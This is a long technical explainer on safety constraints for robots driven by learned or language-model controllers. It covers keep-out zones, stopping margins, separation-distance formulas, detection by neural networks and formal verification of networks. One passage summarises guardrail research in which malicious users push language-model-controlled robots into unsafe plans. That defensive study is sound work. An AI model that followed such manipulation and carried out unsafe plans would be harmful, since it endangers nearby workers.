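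The integrator can also make the worker wait until the robot's tool has left the shared space. A pair of safety outputs goes low whenever a monitored point has crossed a chosen plane. If these outputs control the lock on a gate, the gate stays locked until the tool is out, so the robot doesn't have to brake before the worker's hand reaches it.

Another limitation is that planes move with a mobile robot. Universal Robots' *Safety Related Functions and Interfaces* specifies that positions are relative to the robot's base, so a plane that protects a tray moves away from the tray when the vehicle carrying the arm drives off.

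### How much larger the configured zone must be

The zone that an integrator enters in the settings must be larger than the region that needs protection. The margin has to cover the position tolerance, the distance the arm travels after the monitor reacts, and anything that sticks out beyond the monitored spheres. Suppose the worker's hands may be anywhere above a tray measuring 0.4 by 0.3 m, an area of 0.12 m², and the example arm has the same 40 mm tolerance. If the spheres cover the whole load, the zone grows as follows:

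| Behaviour at the boundary | Margin on each side | Area of the zone |
|---|---|---|
| The robot slows down in advance and stays outside | 0.04 m | 0.18 m² |
| It starts to stop on crossing, at 0.5 m/s | 0.115 m | 0.33 m² |
| It starts to stop on crossing, at 1.5 m/s | 0.415 m | 1.39 m² |

In the last case, the zone covers more than 11 times the area of the tray and takes up much of the workspace of an arm with a 1 m reach, so slowing down in advance is worthwhile. Large industrial robots need much bigger margins. ABB's *New braking distance simulator improves safety and reduces robotic cell footprint* warns that speed, payload and inertia can make a robot stop outside its safety zone, sometimes by several metres. ABB claims that simulating the exact stopping distance, instead of adding a general safety margin, can save up to 25% of a cell's space.

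### Dropped parts and trapped workers

A robot can obey all its zones and still injure someone. If the example arm's gripper opens 1 m above the floor while the tool is moving horizontally at 1.5 m/s, the bracket falls for 0.45 s and lands 0.68 m further on. It can hit a worker's foot inside a zone that the tool never entered. Nobody can brake a falling bracket, so the constraint has to apply before the release. At a height h, with g = 9.8 m/s² for gravity, the point

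x + v·√(2h/g)

must be outside the zone, where x is the tool's horizontal position and v its horizontal velocity. A tool moving upwards would throw the part further still.

A safety stop can make a robot drop its load. On Universal Robots' arms, an emergency stop cuts power to the motors and to the tool's electrical connections. A gripper that needs power from those connections to hold a part will then release it, whereas a gripper held closed by a spring will not. The company's safeguard stop, which a light curtain or scanner triggers, leaves the tool connections unaffected. In either case, the robot's safety system does not monitor whether the gripper works. According to IBF Solutions, the 2025 standards require that a normal stop not release the load unintentionally. A learned controller may command the gripper as well as the arm, so a plant should also restrict where, and at what tool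 speed, the gripper may open.

Trapping is harder to express as a zone. Suppose a wall is just behind a worker, and the arm stops at the edge of its keep-in zone with the worker's chest between the arm's elbow and the wall. No part of the robot is in a forbidden place, and its speed is zero. Once the power is off, the brakes hold the arm there. Part 2 of ISO 10218 covers the prevention of trapping, alongside restricted spaces. A common remedy is to leave enough room for a body. The machinery standard ISO 13854 sets the minimum gap to avoid crushing a body at 500 mm, so with a 40 mm tolerance the boundary should be at least 540 mm from the wall. If the arm starts braking only when it crosses the boundary, at 1.5 m/s, the boundary should be 915 mm from the wall.

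Where there is no room for such a gap, the robot has to limit its force or back away. Universal Robots' arms back off after exceeding the force limit, but the standard controller performs that movement, and the company does not count it as part of the safety function. The arms also limit clamping torque at the wrist, but integrators can disable this limit.

A rule for moving a robot out of a restricted zone can make things worse for a trapped worker. After certain zone violations, Brooks Automation's controller lets an operator move the arm under power only in directions that reduce the violation. If those directions lead towards the worker, the operator cannot use power to move the arm away. An operator who is present can still cut the motor power and push the arm away by hand.

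### Regions that are dangerous only with a certain load

Whether a region is safe can depend on what the robot is carrying. In an example from *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a robot may carry a dry sponge over a laptop on a table but not a cup of water. In the example cell, an arm with an empty padded gripper might be allowed to pass near the worker's side of the tray, but one holding a sharp-edged bracket should not be.

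A zone's condition can already include the load, as in "the tool stays out of Z while the gripper holds a bracket". But somebody has to list the dangerous combinations, and the robot has to recognise them. Brunke and colleagues automated both steps. Cameras build a labelled three-dimensional map of the scene, and a language model, GPT-4o, identifies which spatial relationships between the held object and each object in the scene would be unsafe. If one of these is "above the laptop", the software extends the laptop's shape upwards beyond the robot's reach and treats the result as a keep-out zone. It converts this zone into joint angles. A safety filter then changes the commanded joint speeds only as much as needed to keep the tool outside the zone, and it lowers the approach speed further when the model's output indicates caution.

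The team tested eight combinations of scene and held object, with five human-steered movements for each. With a filter that prevented only collisions, the robot broke at least one rule 31 to 65% of the time in five of the combinations. It broke none with the new filter. This test measured only whether the robot obeyed the rules the language model produced, and those rules may be wrong. The model found 99% of a set of more than 50 correct rules, but only 60% of the rules it produced were needed. The team had adjusted the prompt until it did well on those same examples, so accuracy on new scenes may be lower. The load-dependent zones also restrict only the end of the arm, so the elbow could hit a person even while the held cup stays clear of a laptop.

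### The argument for context

Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond alignment*, argue that robots controlled by large general-purpose AI models need safeguards that take account of context. Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) gives their reasons. A chatbot can refuse to give bomb-making instructions regardless of who asks, but a robot's action may be harmless in one place and dangerous in another. The arm movement that safely pours hot water into a mug can also pour it onto someone's hand. Shutting down at predefined limits was often enough when engineers could anticipate most risks, but a robot that follows open-ended instructions in unfamiliar places will encounter risks they did not anticipate. The researchers propose explicit written rules for the AI model, safety checks at several stages, and training data that includes information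 about safety.

*AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) calls for zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter, as part of safety layers "that don't depend on the AI being right". Barez also observes that current AI models struggle to make context-aware physical judgements in real time, which is a problem for any system that relies on such a model to define its zones.

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, a system of this kind for a wheeled robot. A language model receives general rules, such as "do not harm humans", and a map of the robot's surroundings, and turns them into formal constraints on specific actions. For example, a constraint may forbid the robot from ever driving to a particular region. A conventional algorithm then checks the robot's plan against the constraints. The model that writes the constraints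 never sees the user's instructions, so a malicious user can't use those instructions to change them. In tests with malicious users, the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out fell from 92.3% to below 2.5%. The researchers also proved that the final plan always satisfies the constraints, but they acknowledge that the plan is safe only if the language model inferred the right constraints.

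CORE, a later system from the same group, works directly from camera images. Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, describe how a vision-language model identifies hazards such as a forklift or a row of traffic cones and marks the area around or between them as forbidden. They ran 60 simulated trials in a warehouse, a hospital and a residential area, half of them with a goal that would lead the robot into danger. These are the shares of dangerous trials in which each method kept the robot safe:

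| Source of the rules | Dangerous trials handled safely |
|---|---|
| Obstacle avoidance only | 0% |
| Language model, before seeing the site | 16.6% |
| CORE, while the robot runs | 93.3% |
| Correct rules supplied in advance | 96.6% |

Inferring rules on site worked much better than guessing them beforehand. But correct rules supplied in advance did at least as well, and a factory cell's integrator knows the site well enough to supply them. The case for CORE's approach is therefore strongest for robots that enter places nobody has surveyed.

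### What a plant gives up without a fixed rule

With a fixed zone, an engineer can measure the boundary, drive the arm up to it and prove that the arm stops in time. The proof stays valid as long as the arm and its settings don't change. If a model infers the zone, the engineer can prove only that the robot obeys whatever rule the model produces. Proving that the rule is right is difficult because it requires defining a hazard in terms of pixels.

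CORE's vision-language model predicted unsafe areas correctly in 85% of cases and took 4.1 s on average to respond. In that time, the example arm at full speed would travel about 6 m, many times its own reach. In the simulated trials that failed because of wrong context, the model identified a hazard too late. The formal guarantee covers 90% of trajectories, provided that the estimate of the model's error rate is sound. A bracket-packing robot that made 360 movements an hour under such a guarantee could violate its zones 36 times an hour, whereas performance level d allows less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. A mobile robot's journeys differ from packing cycles, but no plausible correction for that difference would close the gap.

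Unnecessary rules can also cause harm. If a new zone appears around the robot's arm, the robot is already in violation and has to stop where it is or move out, possibly towards somebody.

For a cell that handles a few known parts, a plant can keep the fixed rule and still account for context by defining a zone for each part. A sensor identifies the part in the gripper to select its zone, and all the zones apply together when the reading is uncertain. A language model can help draft the list of zones. *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses one at the design stage to turn the text of a safety standard into a formal condition for engineers to check. During operation, a fixed rule then decides whether the robot runs at full speed, slows down or stops.

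Where the loads and surroundings are too varied to list in advance, a model could propose extra zones while the robot runs, provided it can never remove or shrink the fixed ones. If the model fails to propose a zone that stops the robot from carrying water over a laptop, the laptop may be ruined, but the fixed zone that protects the worker's head still applies.

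## Keeping a distance from a moving person

A fixed zone protects the space above a tray, but a worker who walks through the cell can be anywhere. Speed and separation monitoring slows or stops the robot so that the gap between them never falls below the protective separation distance, the smallest gap at which the robot can still stop before they touch. As a constraint, it joins speed and place:

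v = 0 or d ≥ S(v)

Here v is the robot's speed, d is the distance between the nearest points of the robot and the person, and S(v) is the protective separation distance at that speed. The robot's nearest point may be its elbow or the far end of a bracket. The rule sets a speed limit that falls as the person comes closer. Equivalently, it sets a restricted zone around the person that grows as the robot speeds up.

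The formula for S comes from ISO/TS 15066. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) reports that the details are now in a mandatory annex to Part 2 of ISO 10218.

### The protective separation distance

The formula assumes the worst case, in which the person walks straight at the robot and the robot moves straight at the person until it stops:

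S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

- S_h is how far the person walks while the robot reacts and brakes.
- S_r is how far the robot travels during its reaction time.
- S_s is how far the robot travels while braking.
- C is how far a hand or arm can reach past the edge of the sensor's field before the sensor detects it.
- Z_d is the possible error in the person's measured position.
- Z_r is the possible error in the robot's position.

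With a walking speed v_h, a reaction time T and a deceleration a, the first three terms are v_h·(T + v/a), v·T and v²/(2a). Suppose the last three add up to 0.2 m in the example cell. The robot then needs these distances:

| Term | At 0.25 m/s | At 1.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel | 0.24 m | 0.64 m |
| Robot's travel before braking | 0.025 m | 0.15 m |
| Robot's travel while braking | 0.006 m | 0.225 m |
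| Reach and position errors | 0.2 m | 0.2 m |
| Protective separation distance | 0.47 m | 1.22 m |

The person's walking accounts for just over half of the total distance at both speeds. Better brakes help mainly by giving the person less time to walk before the arm stops. If the arm braked at 10 m/s² instead of 5 m/s², the distance at full speed would fall by 0.35 m, including 0.24 m because the person would not walk as far.

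Engineers can also solve the formula for the highest speed allowed at a given distance. Parma and colleagues use this version as the conventional baseline in their experiments. With K for the sum of the last three terms, it is

v = √(v_h² + a²T² + 2a(d − K)) − aT − v_h

The example arm may move at 1.19 m/s when the worker is 1.0 m away and at 0.51 m/s when the worker is 0.6 m away. At 0.36 m it must be stationary. A straight line from zero at 0.36 m to full speed at 1.22 m stays below the curve of allowed speeds everywhere, by at most 0.1 m/s. A controller can therefore use the line, which is easier to check, and lose little speed.

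Most of the practical difficulty comes from the equation's inputs. Marvel and Norcross (2016) examined and tested the equation at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*. They describe monitoring by external observer systems that a plant builds into the cell. The robot controller then supplies the arm's speed and position, while a scanner or camera supplies the person's position. If the camera's reading is 50 ms older than the reaction time allows for, the person may be 0.08 m closer than the calculation assumes.

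Calculating the required distance from the robot's current speed is also risky, because a learned controller may command a higher speed a moment later. If the example arm can accelerate at 4 m/s² throughout its reaction time, as in the fault considered earlier, the required distance is 1.50 m instead of 1.22 m.

The direction of the robot's motion matters too. Parma and colleagues calculate how fast each monitored point on the robot moves along the line to each of 18 points on the person's body. The robot doesn't need to brake for a point that is moving away from the person, but another point on the arm may be approaching at the same moment.

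### Approach speeds and reach in ISO 13855

The walking speed of 1.6 m/s comes from ISO 13855, the standard for positioning light curtains, scanners and other safeguards. The current edition is ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024). The safety-equipment manufacturer Pilz explains its basic formula in *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*:

S = K·T + D_DS + Z

In this formula, K is the approach speed, T is the total time until the machine has stopped, D_DS is the reach past the safeguard, and Z adds distance for measurement errors and similar factors. T includes braking, unlike the reaction time in the previous formula. The basic formula has no term for the robot's travel because it applies to a fixed hazard zone, which for a robot can include everywhere the arm can reach. For a moving hazard, the new edition adds the hazard's travel as a separate term. With the example's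 numbers and no acceleration, that term is 0.375 m, the same as the stopping distance calculated earlier.

K is 1.6 m/s for walking and 2.0 m/s for hands and arms. If the distance calculated with 2.0 m/s exceeds 0.5 m, the engineer may use 1.6 m/s instead, but the result must be at least 0.5 m. In the example at 0.25 m/s, the hand speed gives 0.53 m and the walking speed gives 0.47 m, so the engineer may reduce the distance to 0.5 m.

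DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026) applies the current edition to cameras and scanners that monitor a volume of space. DGUV, the umbrella organisation of Germany's statutory accident insurers, also reports a test of the approach speeds in which twenty people did assembly work next to a virtual robot. Their movements confirmed both 1.6 m/s for walking and 2.0 m/s for hands. The participants were doing routine work, so the test provides little evidence of how fast people move when they are in a hurry.

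The allowance for reach depends on the smallest object that the sensor reliably detects. A sensor that detects objects 55 mm across will typically notice an upper arm, so only the forearm and hand can get through unseen, and the reach is 388 mm. At 70 mm it may miss the whole arm, and the reach jumps to 850 mm. DGUV adds 50 mm for position error and a further supplement equal to the detectable size. In place of the 0.2 m assumed for the example cell, these values give:

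| Smallest object detected | Reach and supplements | Distance at 0.25 m/s | Distance at 1.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 mm | 0.49 m | 0.76 m | 1.51 m |
| 70 mm | 0.97 m | 1.24 m | 1.99 m |
| 200 mm | 1.10 m | 1.37 m | 2.12 m |

The assumed 0.2 m is therefore optimistic for a volume sensor. With the 70 mm sensor, the robot needs more room at 0.25 m/s than it needs at full speed in the original example. Switching to the 55 mm sensor would save 0.48 m, which is more than it would save to double the strength of the brakes.

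### Measuring how the robot stops

The formula's result is only as accurate as the stopping time and distance used in it. Pilz notes that an engineer who measures the stopping time must use the highest of ten measurements, not the average. COVR's *Maintain safe distance*, a test protocol from a European project on robot safety, explains how to take the measurements on a robot arm.

The tester fixes a wire encoder, a device that measures distance by paying out a thin wire, at a place where a person could enter the workspace, and attaches the loose end to the part of the robot that comes closest to that place. The robot must warm up for an hour, then run its final program with its real tool and workpiece. It first makes one movement without stopping, while the encoder records its speed along the path. On later runs, an actuator trips the safety sensor at a chosen point, as a person would, and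 the encoder records the motion until the robot stops. The measured time therefore includes the sensor and controller delays as well as the braking time.

The tester cannot know in advance which moment is worst for a stop, so they try a coarse series of trigger points and then a finer one around the most critical point. COVR recommends repeating each test ten times. In its illustrative results, the sensor is at 1.85 m on the measuring scale. One stop takes 0.49 s and requires the sensor to be at 1.844 m or further, so it passes. Another takes 0.53 s and requires 1.898 m, so it fails. The arm travelled slightly less in the second test, but the person would walk another 64 mm in the extra 0.04 s.

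A learned controller doesn't fit this procedure well, because it may never repeat the recorded movement. COVR suggests testing a grid of positions, directions, speeds and loads when the safety zone and the robot's path and speed change during operation. Ten positions, six directions, three speeds and two loads make 360 cases, or 3,600 stops with ten repetitions each. At one stop a minute, the stops would take 60 hours, and COVR suggests automating such tests.

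COVR also requires a new validation after any change to the robot program. For a learned controller, the plant would have to repeat the measurements whenever it retrains the network. It could make a good case for reusing the earlier measurements if they covered the worst posture, speed and load that the robot's safety functions allow, because a retrained network could not take the arm outside the tested range. If no safety function monitors the speed, COVR requires testing at the robot's maximum speed, even if the program normally runs it more slowly.

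### Fixed margins

A much simpler rule keeps the robot a set distance from people at all times. Temel (2026), in *CT-SAFR*, uses such a rule in software that checks a language model's plans for a simulated warehouse robot. The robot must stay more than 1.5 m from an active worker and 0.8 m from a stationary one. Neither margin depends on the robot's speed or on how quickly it can stop. Applied to the example arm, they compare with the protective separation distance as follows:

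| Robot's speed | Distance needed | With a 0.8 m margin | With a 1.5 m margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 0.47 m | 0.33 m to spare | 1.03 m to spare |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.88 m | 0.08 m short | 0.62 m to spare |
| 1.5 m/s | 1.22 m | 0.42 m short | 0.28 m to spare |
| 2.0 m/s (a faster arm) | 1.60 m | 0.80 m short | 0.10 m short |

The smaller margin is enough while the worker stands still, because the arm and the 0.2 m allowance together take up only 0.575 m at full speed. But a stationary worker can start walking at any moment. A worker who does so 0.8 m from the arm immediately becomes active and is already 0.7 m inside the larger margin.

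Even a fixed margin of 1.5 m is too small for some robots. Parma and colleagues use a slower reaction and weaker braking for the UR10e arm, and an allowance of 0.25 m. With these values, the protective separation distance at 1.5 m/s is 2.13 m. But at low speed, a fixed margin wastes a lot of floor space, since a circle with a radius of 1.5 m covers about ten times the area of one with a radius of 0.47 m.

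With Temel's checks, near misses fell from 47 to 6 over 1,000 simulated hours. The checks also catch contradictions in the language model's reasoning, which no distance formula could do. However, the result doesn't show that the margins suit a real robot. The full set of checks finishes within 462 ms in 95% of cases. If the example arm had to wait that long before reacting to a person, it would need to keep 2.65 m away at full speed.

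A fixed margin is reasonable if an engineer derives it from the formula, using the highest speed that a monitor allows. Many plants do this with a laser scanner, which stops the robot when anyone enters a protective field around it. Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, point out that a field that is too large or too small can reduce productivity. A large field permits a high speed, but passers-by keep stopping the robot. A small field avoids those stops but forces the robot to move more slowly or brake harder, and the drives, fixture or workpiece of a heavy robot may not withstand harder braking.

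In the example cell, an arm speed of 1.5 m/s requires a distance of 1.22 m, and 1.0 m/s requires 0.88 m. If the arm spends a third of each cycle at top speed, slowing it to 1.0 m/s loses about 510 s of production an hour. If each unnecessary stop loses 10 s, the higher speed with its larger field is better unless more than 51 people an hour pass through the strip between the two boundaries.

Bajrami and colleagues measured this traffic with a camera over several shifts in two working cells. They replayed the recorded movements against each possible field, counted the stops it would have caused, and chose the field with the lowest combined loss from stops and slow running. In one cell they could shorten the safety distance from 1.744 to 1.435 m. Productivity rose by 9% on average across the two cells. The companies keep most of the data confidential, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain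 came from the new fields.

Bigger gains may be possible if the robot adapts continuously. In a 15,000-second simulation by Parma and colleagues, a robot that followed the conventional formula completed 41 laps of its task, while one that also accounted for the person's acceleration completed 994. The comparison exaggerates the benefit of accounting for acceleration, because the second robot could also leave its path to get around the person. According to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024), some planners can keep a robot working only about 0.2 m from a person if sensors continuously measure the person's pose.

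### Runners, pallets and a robot at rest

ISO 13855 explicitly excludes running, jumping and falling, and covers only people aged 14 and over. If somebody runs at the example arm at 4 m/s and the sensor detects them at 1.22 m, they collide 0.23 s later, with the arm still moving at 0.86 m/s, even if the whole 0.2 m allowance is free space. To prevent this, the sensor would have to detect the runner at 2.18 m. A plant can widen the detection field, slow the robot, or arrange the cell so that nobody can run straight at it. A sensor that measures people's speed also helps if its range is long enough, because the robot can start to slow before the runner reaches the usual boundary.

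The sensor cannot measure the distance to a person hidden behind a stack of pallets. If the software assumes that nobody is there because it detects nobody, it allows full speed, and a worker who then steps out 0.8 m from the arm is 0.42 m too close. To be safe, the software has to assume that somebody may be standing just behind the edge of every hidden area, so d has to be the distance to the nearest visible person or the nearest such edge, whichever is smaller. While the pallets are 0.8 m away, the arm may move at only 0.87 m/s, even if nobody is behind them. Moving the pallets or adding a second sensor would restore the full speed.

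Objects can also hide people from a sensor mounted overhead. DGUV's solution is to extend the monitored volume upwards in a cone to the sensor, so that any large object that comes between the sensor and the protected space stops the robot. People can crawl under the monitored volume too. In a trial with 43 school pupils aged at least 14, 41 could crawl under a detection zone 300 mm above the floor, but only one could at 200 mm. The normal maximum height is now 200 mm for sensors that detect only whole bodies.

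If a worker walks into a stationary arm, the distance falls to zero through no fault of the robot, so the constraint includes "v = 0". *Safety considerations for autonomous, modular robotics in aerospace manufacturing* describes the aim as preventing the robot from contacting a person while it is in motion. The robot must then remain still, even if the neural network keeps issuing commands, and may restart only when the worker is far enough away for the new speed. Separation monitoring also gives no protection from a hot or sharp tool, such as a soldering iron, which burns a hand just as badly when the arm is at rest.

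### When a neural network measures the distance

A laser scanner detects a person and a cardboard box in the same way. A camera with a neural network can distinguish the two, which avoids unnecessary stops. But the network then supplies d, so its mistakes directly affect the constraint.

*Monitoring RAS operation*, guidance from the University of York by Wang, Wang and colleagues, describes a system of this kind with a camera above the cell. A network draws boxes around the worker and the robot, and software converts the corners of the boxes into positions on the floor. The system classifies the situation as safe if the boxes don't overlap, as a potential risk if they overlap slightly, and as dangerous if the overlap exceeds 10 pixels. Reacting only once the boxes overlap is much too late for the example arm, which needs a gap of 1.22 m at full speed. To enforce that separation, the software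 would have to extend the robot's box by S(v) on every side before checking for overlap.

The position of a box is also uncertain. Wang and colleagues repeated the camera calibration five times and found a spread of 5 cm. They widen the boxes by 5 cm for 68% confidence, 10 cm for 95% and 15 cm for 99.7%. In general, if the error is at most e, the robot has to satisfy

measured distance − e ≥ S(v)

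But the 5 cm covers only the calibration, not the network's own errors in drawing the box. A poor calibration also shifts the boxes in every frame, so averaging over many frames doesn't remove the error.

Bricher and Müller measured the networks' errors by comparing their output with markers on a person's body. The most accurate of their four networks had error estimates of 7 to 15 cm, depending on the direction. Another, which only draws a box around the whole body, had estimates of up to 77 cm, partly because the nearest marker was not always the point the network had found. These estimates add one standard deviation to the average error, so larger errors will occur regularly. At 6 m from the camera, the depth error for some body parts exceeded 0.5 m.

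Delay affects the required distance even more. If the example arm took as long to react as the delays Bricher and Müller measured, at full speed it would need a distance of about 1.9 m with their fastest network and 3.4 m with their most accurate one.

An error bound does not help if the network fails to detect the person at all. Wang and colleagues discard any detection with a confidence below 80%, so their system ignores a shape that the network rates as 75% likely to be a person. This avoids stops when no one is there, but a false alarm only delays work by a few seconds, while a miss may cause an injury. A much lower threshold would be safer but would cause more stops.

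The network may miss a person in one image and find them in the next. At 30 images a second, each missed image adds 33 ms to the reaction time and about 0.1 m to the distance that the example arm needs at full speed. Allowing for three misses in a row would add 0.31 m. Misses are not independent, because an unusual posture or a partly hidden body looks much the same in the next image. If the network misses a person in 1% of images, three misses in a row are therefore more likely than the one in a million that independence would imply. Software can reduce the risk by treating a person who disappears as still present, and possibly moving at 1.6 m/s in any direction, until a sensor confirms that the space is empty.

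In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) describe an unfenced two-armed robot that inserted and soldered cables in electric motors on a working production line in South Korea. A neural network processed a laser sensor's measurements to detect obstacles of any kind, so it did not have to recognise people as such. The robot slowed to a speed meant to be safe for contact when an obstacle was in an outer zone, and stopped when one was in an inner zone.

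The robot ran for 5 hours and 10 minutes and produced 108 motors. A worker had to load or unload it every 12 to 15 minutes, roughly 20 to 25 visits in total. Even if the network detected the worker every time, so few visits can only show, at 95% confidence, that it misses the worker on fewer than about 12 to 15% of visits.

Performance level d is much stricter. It allows less than one dangerous failure in a million hours, which at five visits an hour means missing fewer than one visit in five million. To show this by testing alone, a plant would need 15 million visits without a miss, which would take about 340 years at that rate. Wang and colleagues say their approach is not certified for industrial use and should not be a robot's only safety system.

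Bajrami and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping their camera and its neural network out of the safety system. The network only gathers statistics on where people walk. The existing laser scanner still stops the robot, and a safety engineer reviews each proposed scanner field before the plant adopts it. If the network fails to detect someone, the proposed field may be less productive, but the scanner still protects that person. The companies required this separation before allowing the camera into their cells.

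## Proving that a network never issues a forbidden command

Testing alone could take centuries to show that a network meets performance level d, but a computer can sometimes prove in seconds that a small network never issues a forbidden command. The proof covers only what the network outputs for a given input. It doesn't show that a series of safe commands produces safe motion, which also depends on how the arm responds.

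### Input ranges and output ranges

Fink, Adiego and colleagues, in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, give the general form of such a property. For a network f, a set of inputs X and a set of permitted outputs Y, it is

x ∈ X ⟹ f(x) ∈ Y

The proof must show that every input in one set gives an output in another. The sets are usually boxes, with a lower and an upper limit for each number.

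Suppose the network in the example cell receives the distance d from the tool to the tray's restricted zone, in metres, and outputs a speed v towards the zone, in m/s. One speed limit and one zone rule for it are:

- **Speed limit:** if 0 ≤ d ≤ 1, then v ≤ 1.5.
- **Zone rule:** if 0 ≤ d ≤ 0.1, then v ≤ 0.25.

The speed limit hardly needs a proof, because software can clip the command to 1.5 m/s. Proof is more useful for the zone rule, where the limit depends on the input. But this zone rule is too weak on its own, because the arm needs 31 mm to stop from 0.25 m/s, so a tool 20 mm from the edge could satisfy the rule and still enter the zone. The rule v ≤ 2d fixes this by limiting the output speed v in proportion to the input distance d. With the example's reaction time and braking, an arm that meets this limit can stop before the edge from any distance up to 2 m.

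### Searching for a counterexample

A solver, or verifier, searches for an input that breaks the rule. For the zone rule, it looks for a d between 0 and 0.1 at which v exceeds 0.25. If it finds one, the rule is false and the engineers can examine that case. If it shows that none exists, the rule holds throughout the range. If it runs out of time, the rule is neither proved nor disproved.

Finding a counterexample is often easier than proving that there is none. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual contest in which solvers work on the same networks and rules under a time limit. One entry, SuperSimple, was a deliberately basic program that searched for counterexamples and then made a single attempt at a proof. It found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with 1,182 for the winner, α,β-CROWN,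 but completed only 544 proofs to the winner's 1,982.

### A network with two neurons

Many networks are built from weighted sums and a simple function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. This network has two ReLU neurons:

v = 2·ReLU(d) − 2·ReLU(d − 0.5)

The commanded speed rises from 0 at the zone's edge to 1 m/s at half a metre, and stays at 1 m/s beyond that.

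The simplest way to bound the output is to pass intervals through the network. If d is between 0 and 0.1, ReLU(d) is also between 0 and 0.1. The second neuron receives a number between −0.5 and −0.4, so its output is always 0. The speed is therefore at most 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 m/s, which proves the zone rule.

The same method fails for the speed limit. If d is between 0 and 1, the first neuron's output is between 0 and 1 and the second's is between 0 and 0.5. The method therefore gives an upper bound of 2 × 1 − 2 × 0 = 2 m/s, although the true maximum is 1 m/s. The bound is too high because it combines the first neuron's output at d = 1 with the second's output at d = 0.5 or less, and no single distance produces both.

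Splitting the range at 0.5 helps with the lower half, where the second neuron is always off and v = 2d ≤ 1. In the upper half, intervals alone still give 2 m/s. There both neurons are on, so the solver can keep d as a symbol instead of replacing it with a range:

v = 2d − 2(d − 0.5) = 1

| Range of d | Method | Bound on v | True maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | Intervals | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0 to 1 | Intervals | 2 | 1 |
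| 0 to 0.5 | Intervals | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 to 1 | Intervals | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 to 1 | Linear terms kept | 1 | 1 |

Keeping the linear terms also proves the stronger zone rule without splitting. Since d is never negative, ReLU(d) = d, so v − 2d = −2·ReLU(d − 0.5), which is never above zero.

Intervals can give a nearly exact bound if the pieces are small enough. Above 0.5, a piece of width w gives a bound of 1 + 2w, so a bound of 1.01 m/s takes 100 pieces. That is easy with one input, but a six-joint arm has at least 12 (an angle and a speed for each joint), and cutting each into 100 pieces would produce 10²⁴ boxes.

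### Bounding, splitting and exact solving

The leading solvers bound the output with linear expressions and split only where they have to. Suppose a neuron receives x and outputs y = ReLU(x), and x may be positive or negative. Then y ≥ s·x holds for any slope s between 0 and 1. In the small network, this gives

v ≤ 2d − 2s(d − 0.5)

With slope s = 0, the bound is 2d, which reaches 2 m/s. Setting s = 1 makes the bound exactly 1 m/s, which proves the limit in one step. α,β-CROWN adjusts such slopes automatically for all neurons together.

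In larger networks, even the best slopes usually leave a gap between the bound and the true maximum. The solver then uses a procedure called branch and bound. It picks an uncertain neuron and bounds the cases where the neuron is on and off separately, discards any case it has proved safe, and splits the rest again. Ladner and colleagues also describe NeuralSAT, a solver that adds conflict-driven learning. This technique, taken from logic solvers, avoids repeating combinations already ruled out.

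For small networks, a solver can hand the whole problem to an exact optimisation program. It represents each uncertain neuron by a switch z that is either 0 or 1. If x lies between l (below zero) and u (above zero), these conditions describe the neuron exactly:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u·z, y ≤ x − l·(1 − z)

The constraints force y to be 0 when z = 0 and to equal x when z = 1. The program then finds the highest possible v over all settings of the switches.

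### Why some networks defeat every solver

With n uncertain neurons, there are up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off, so 64 neurons can produce about 18 billion billion cases. Bounds usually eliminate most of these, but probably no method can verify every ReLU network quickly, because the verification problem is NP-complete. A fast method for all such networks would also give fast solutions to a large family of problems for which none are known.

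One of those puzzles is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes every clause in a list true. A typical clause is "a or b or not c". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the neuron ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 when that clause is false and 0 when it is true. A ReLU network can represent the whole list with one such neuron per clause. Its first output is 1 minus the sum of these neurons' outputs, which equals 1 only if every clause is true.

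The solver could set a variable to a value such as 0.5, so the network needs a second output to detect this. For x between 0 and 1, the expression ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. The second output adds up these expressions for all variables. The puzzle then has a solution exactly when some input makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0.

The 2026 competition included 100 networks that encode 3-SAT puzzles in this way, with up to 100 variables each, and four solvers answered all of them correctly. NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so a proof for a particular robot's network may still be quick, though a small network does not guarantee this.

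### What solvers could handle in 2025 and 2026

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report eight teams and 25 sets of problems. The 2026 contest had 13 solvers and 30 sets. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. These are some of its results:

| Network's task | Parameters | Inputs | Problems settled |
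|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Steering a taxiing aircraft | 203,000 | 4 | 60 of 60 |
| Image recognition (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 of 18 |
| Image recognition (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| Image recognition (vision transformers) | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

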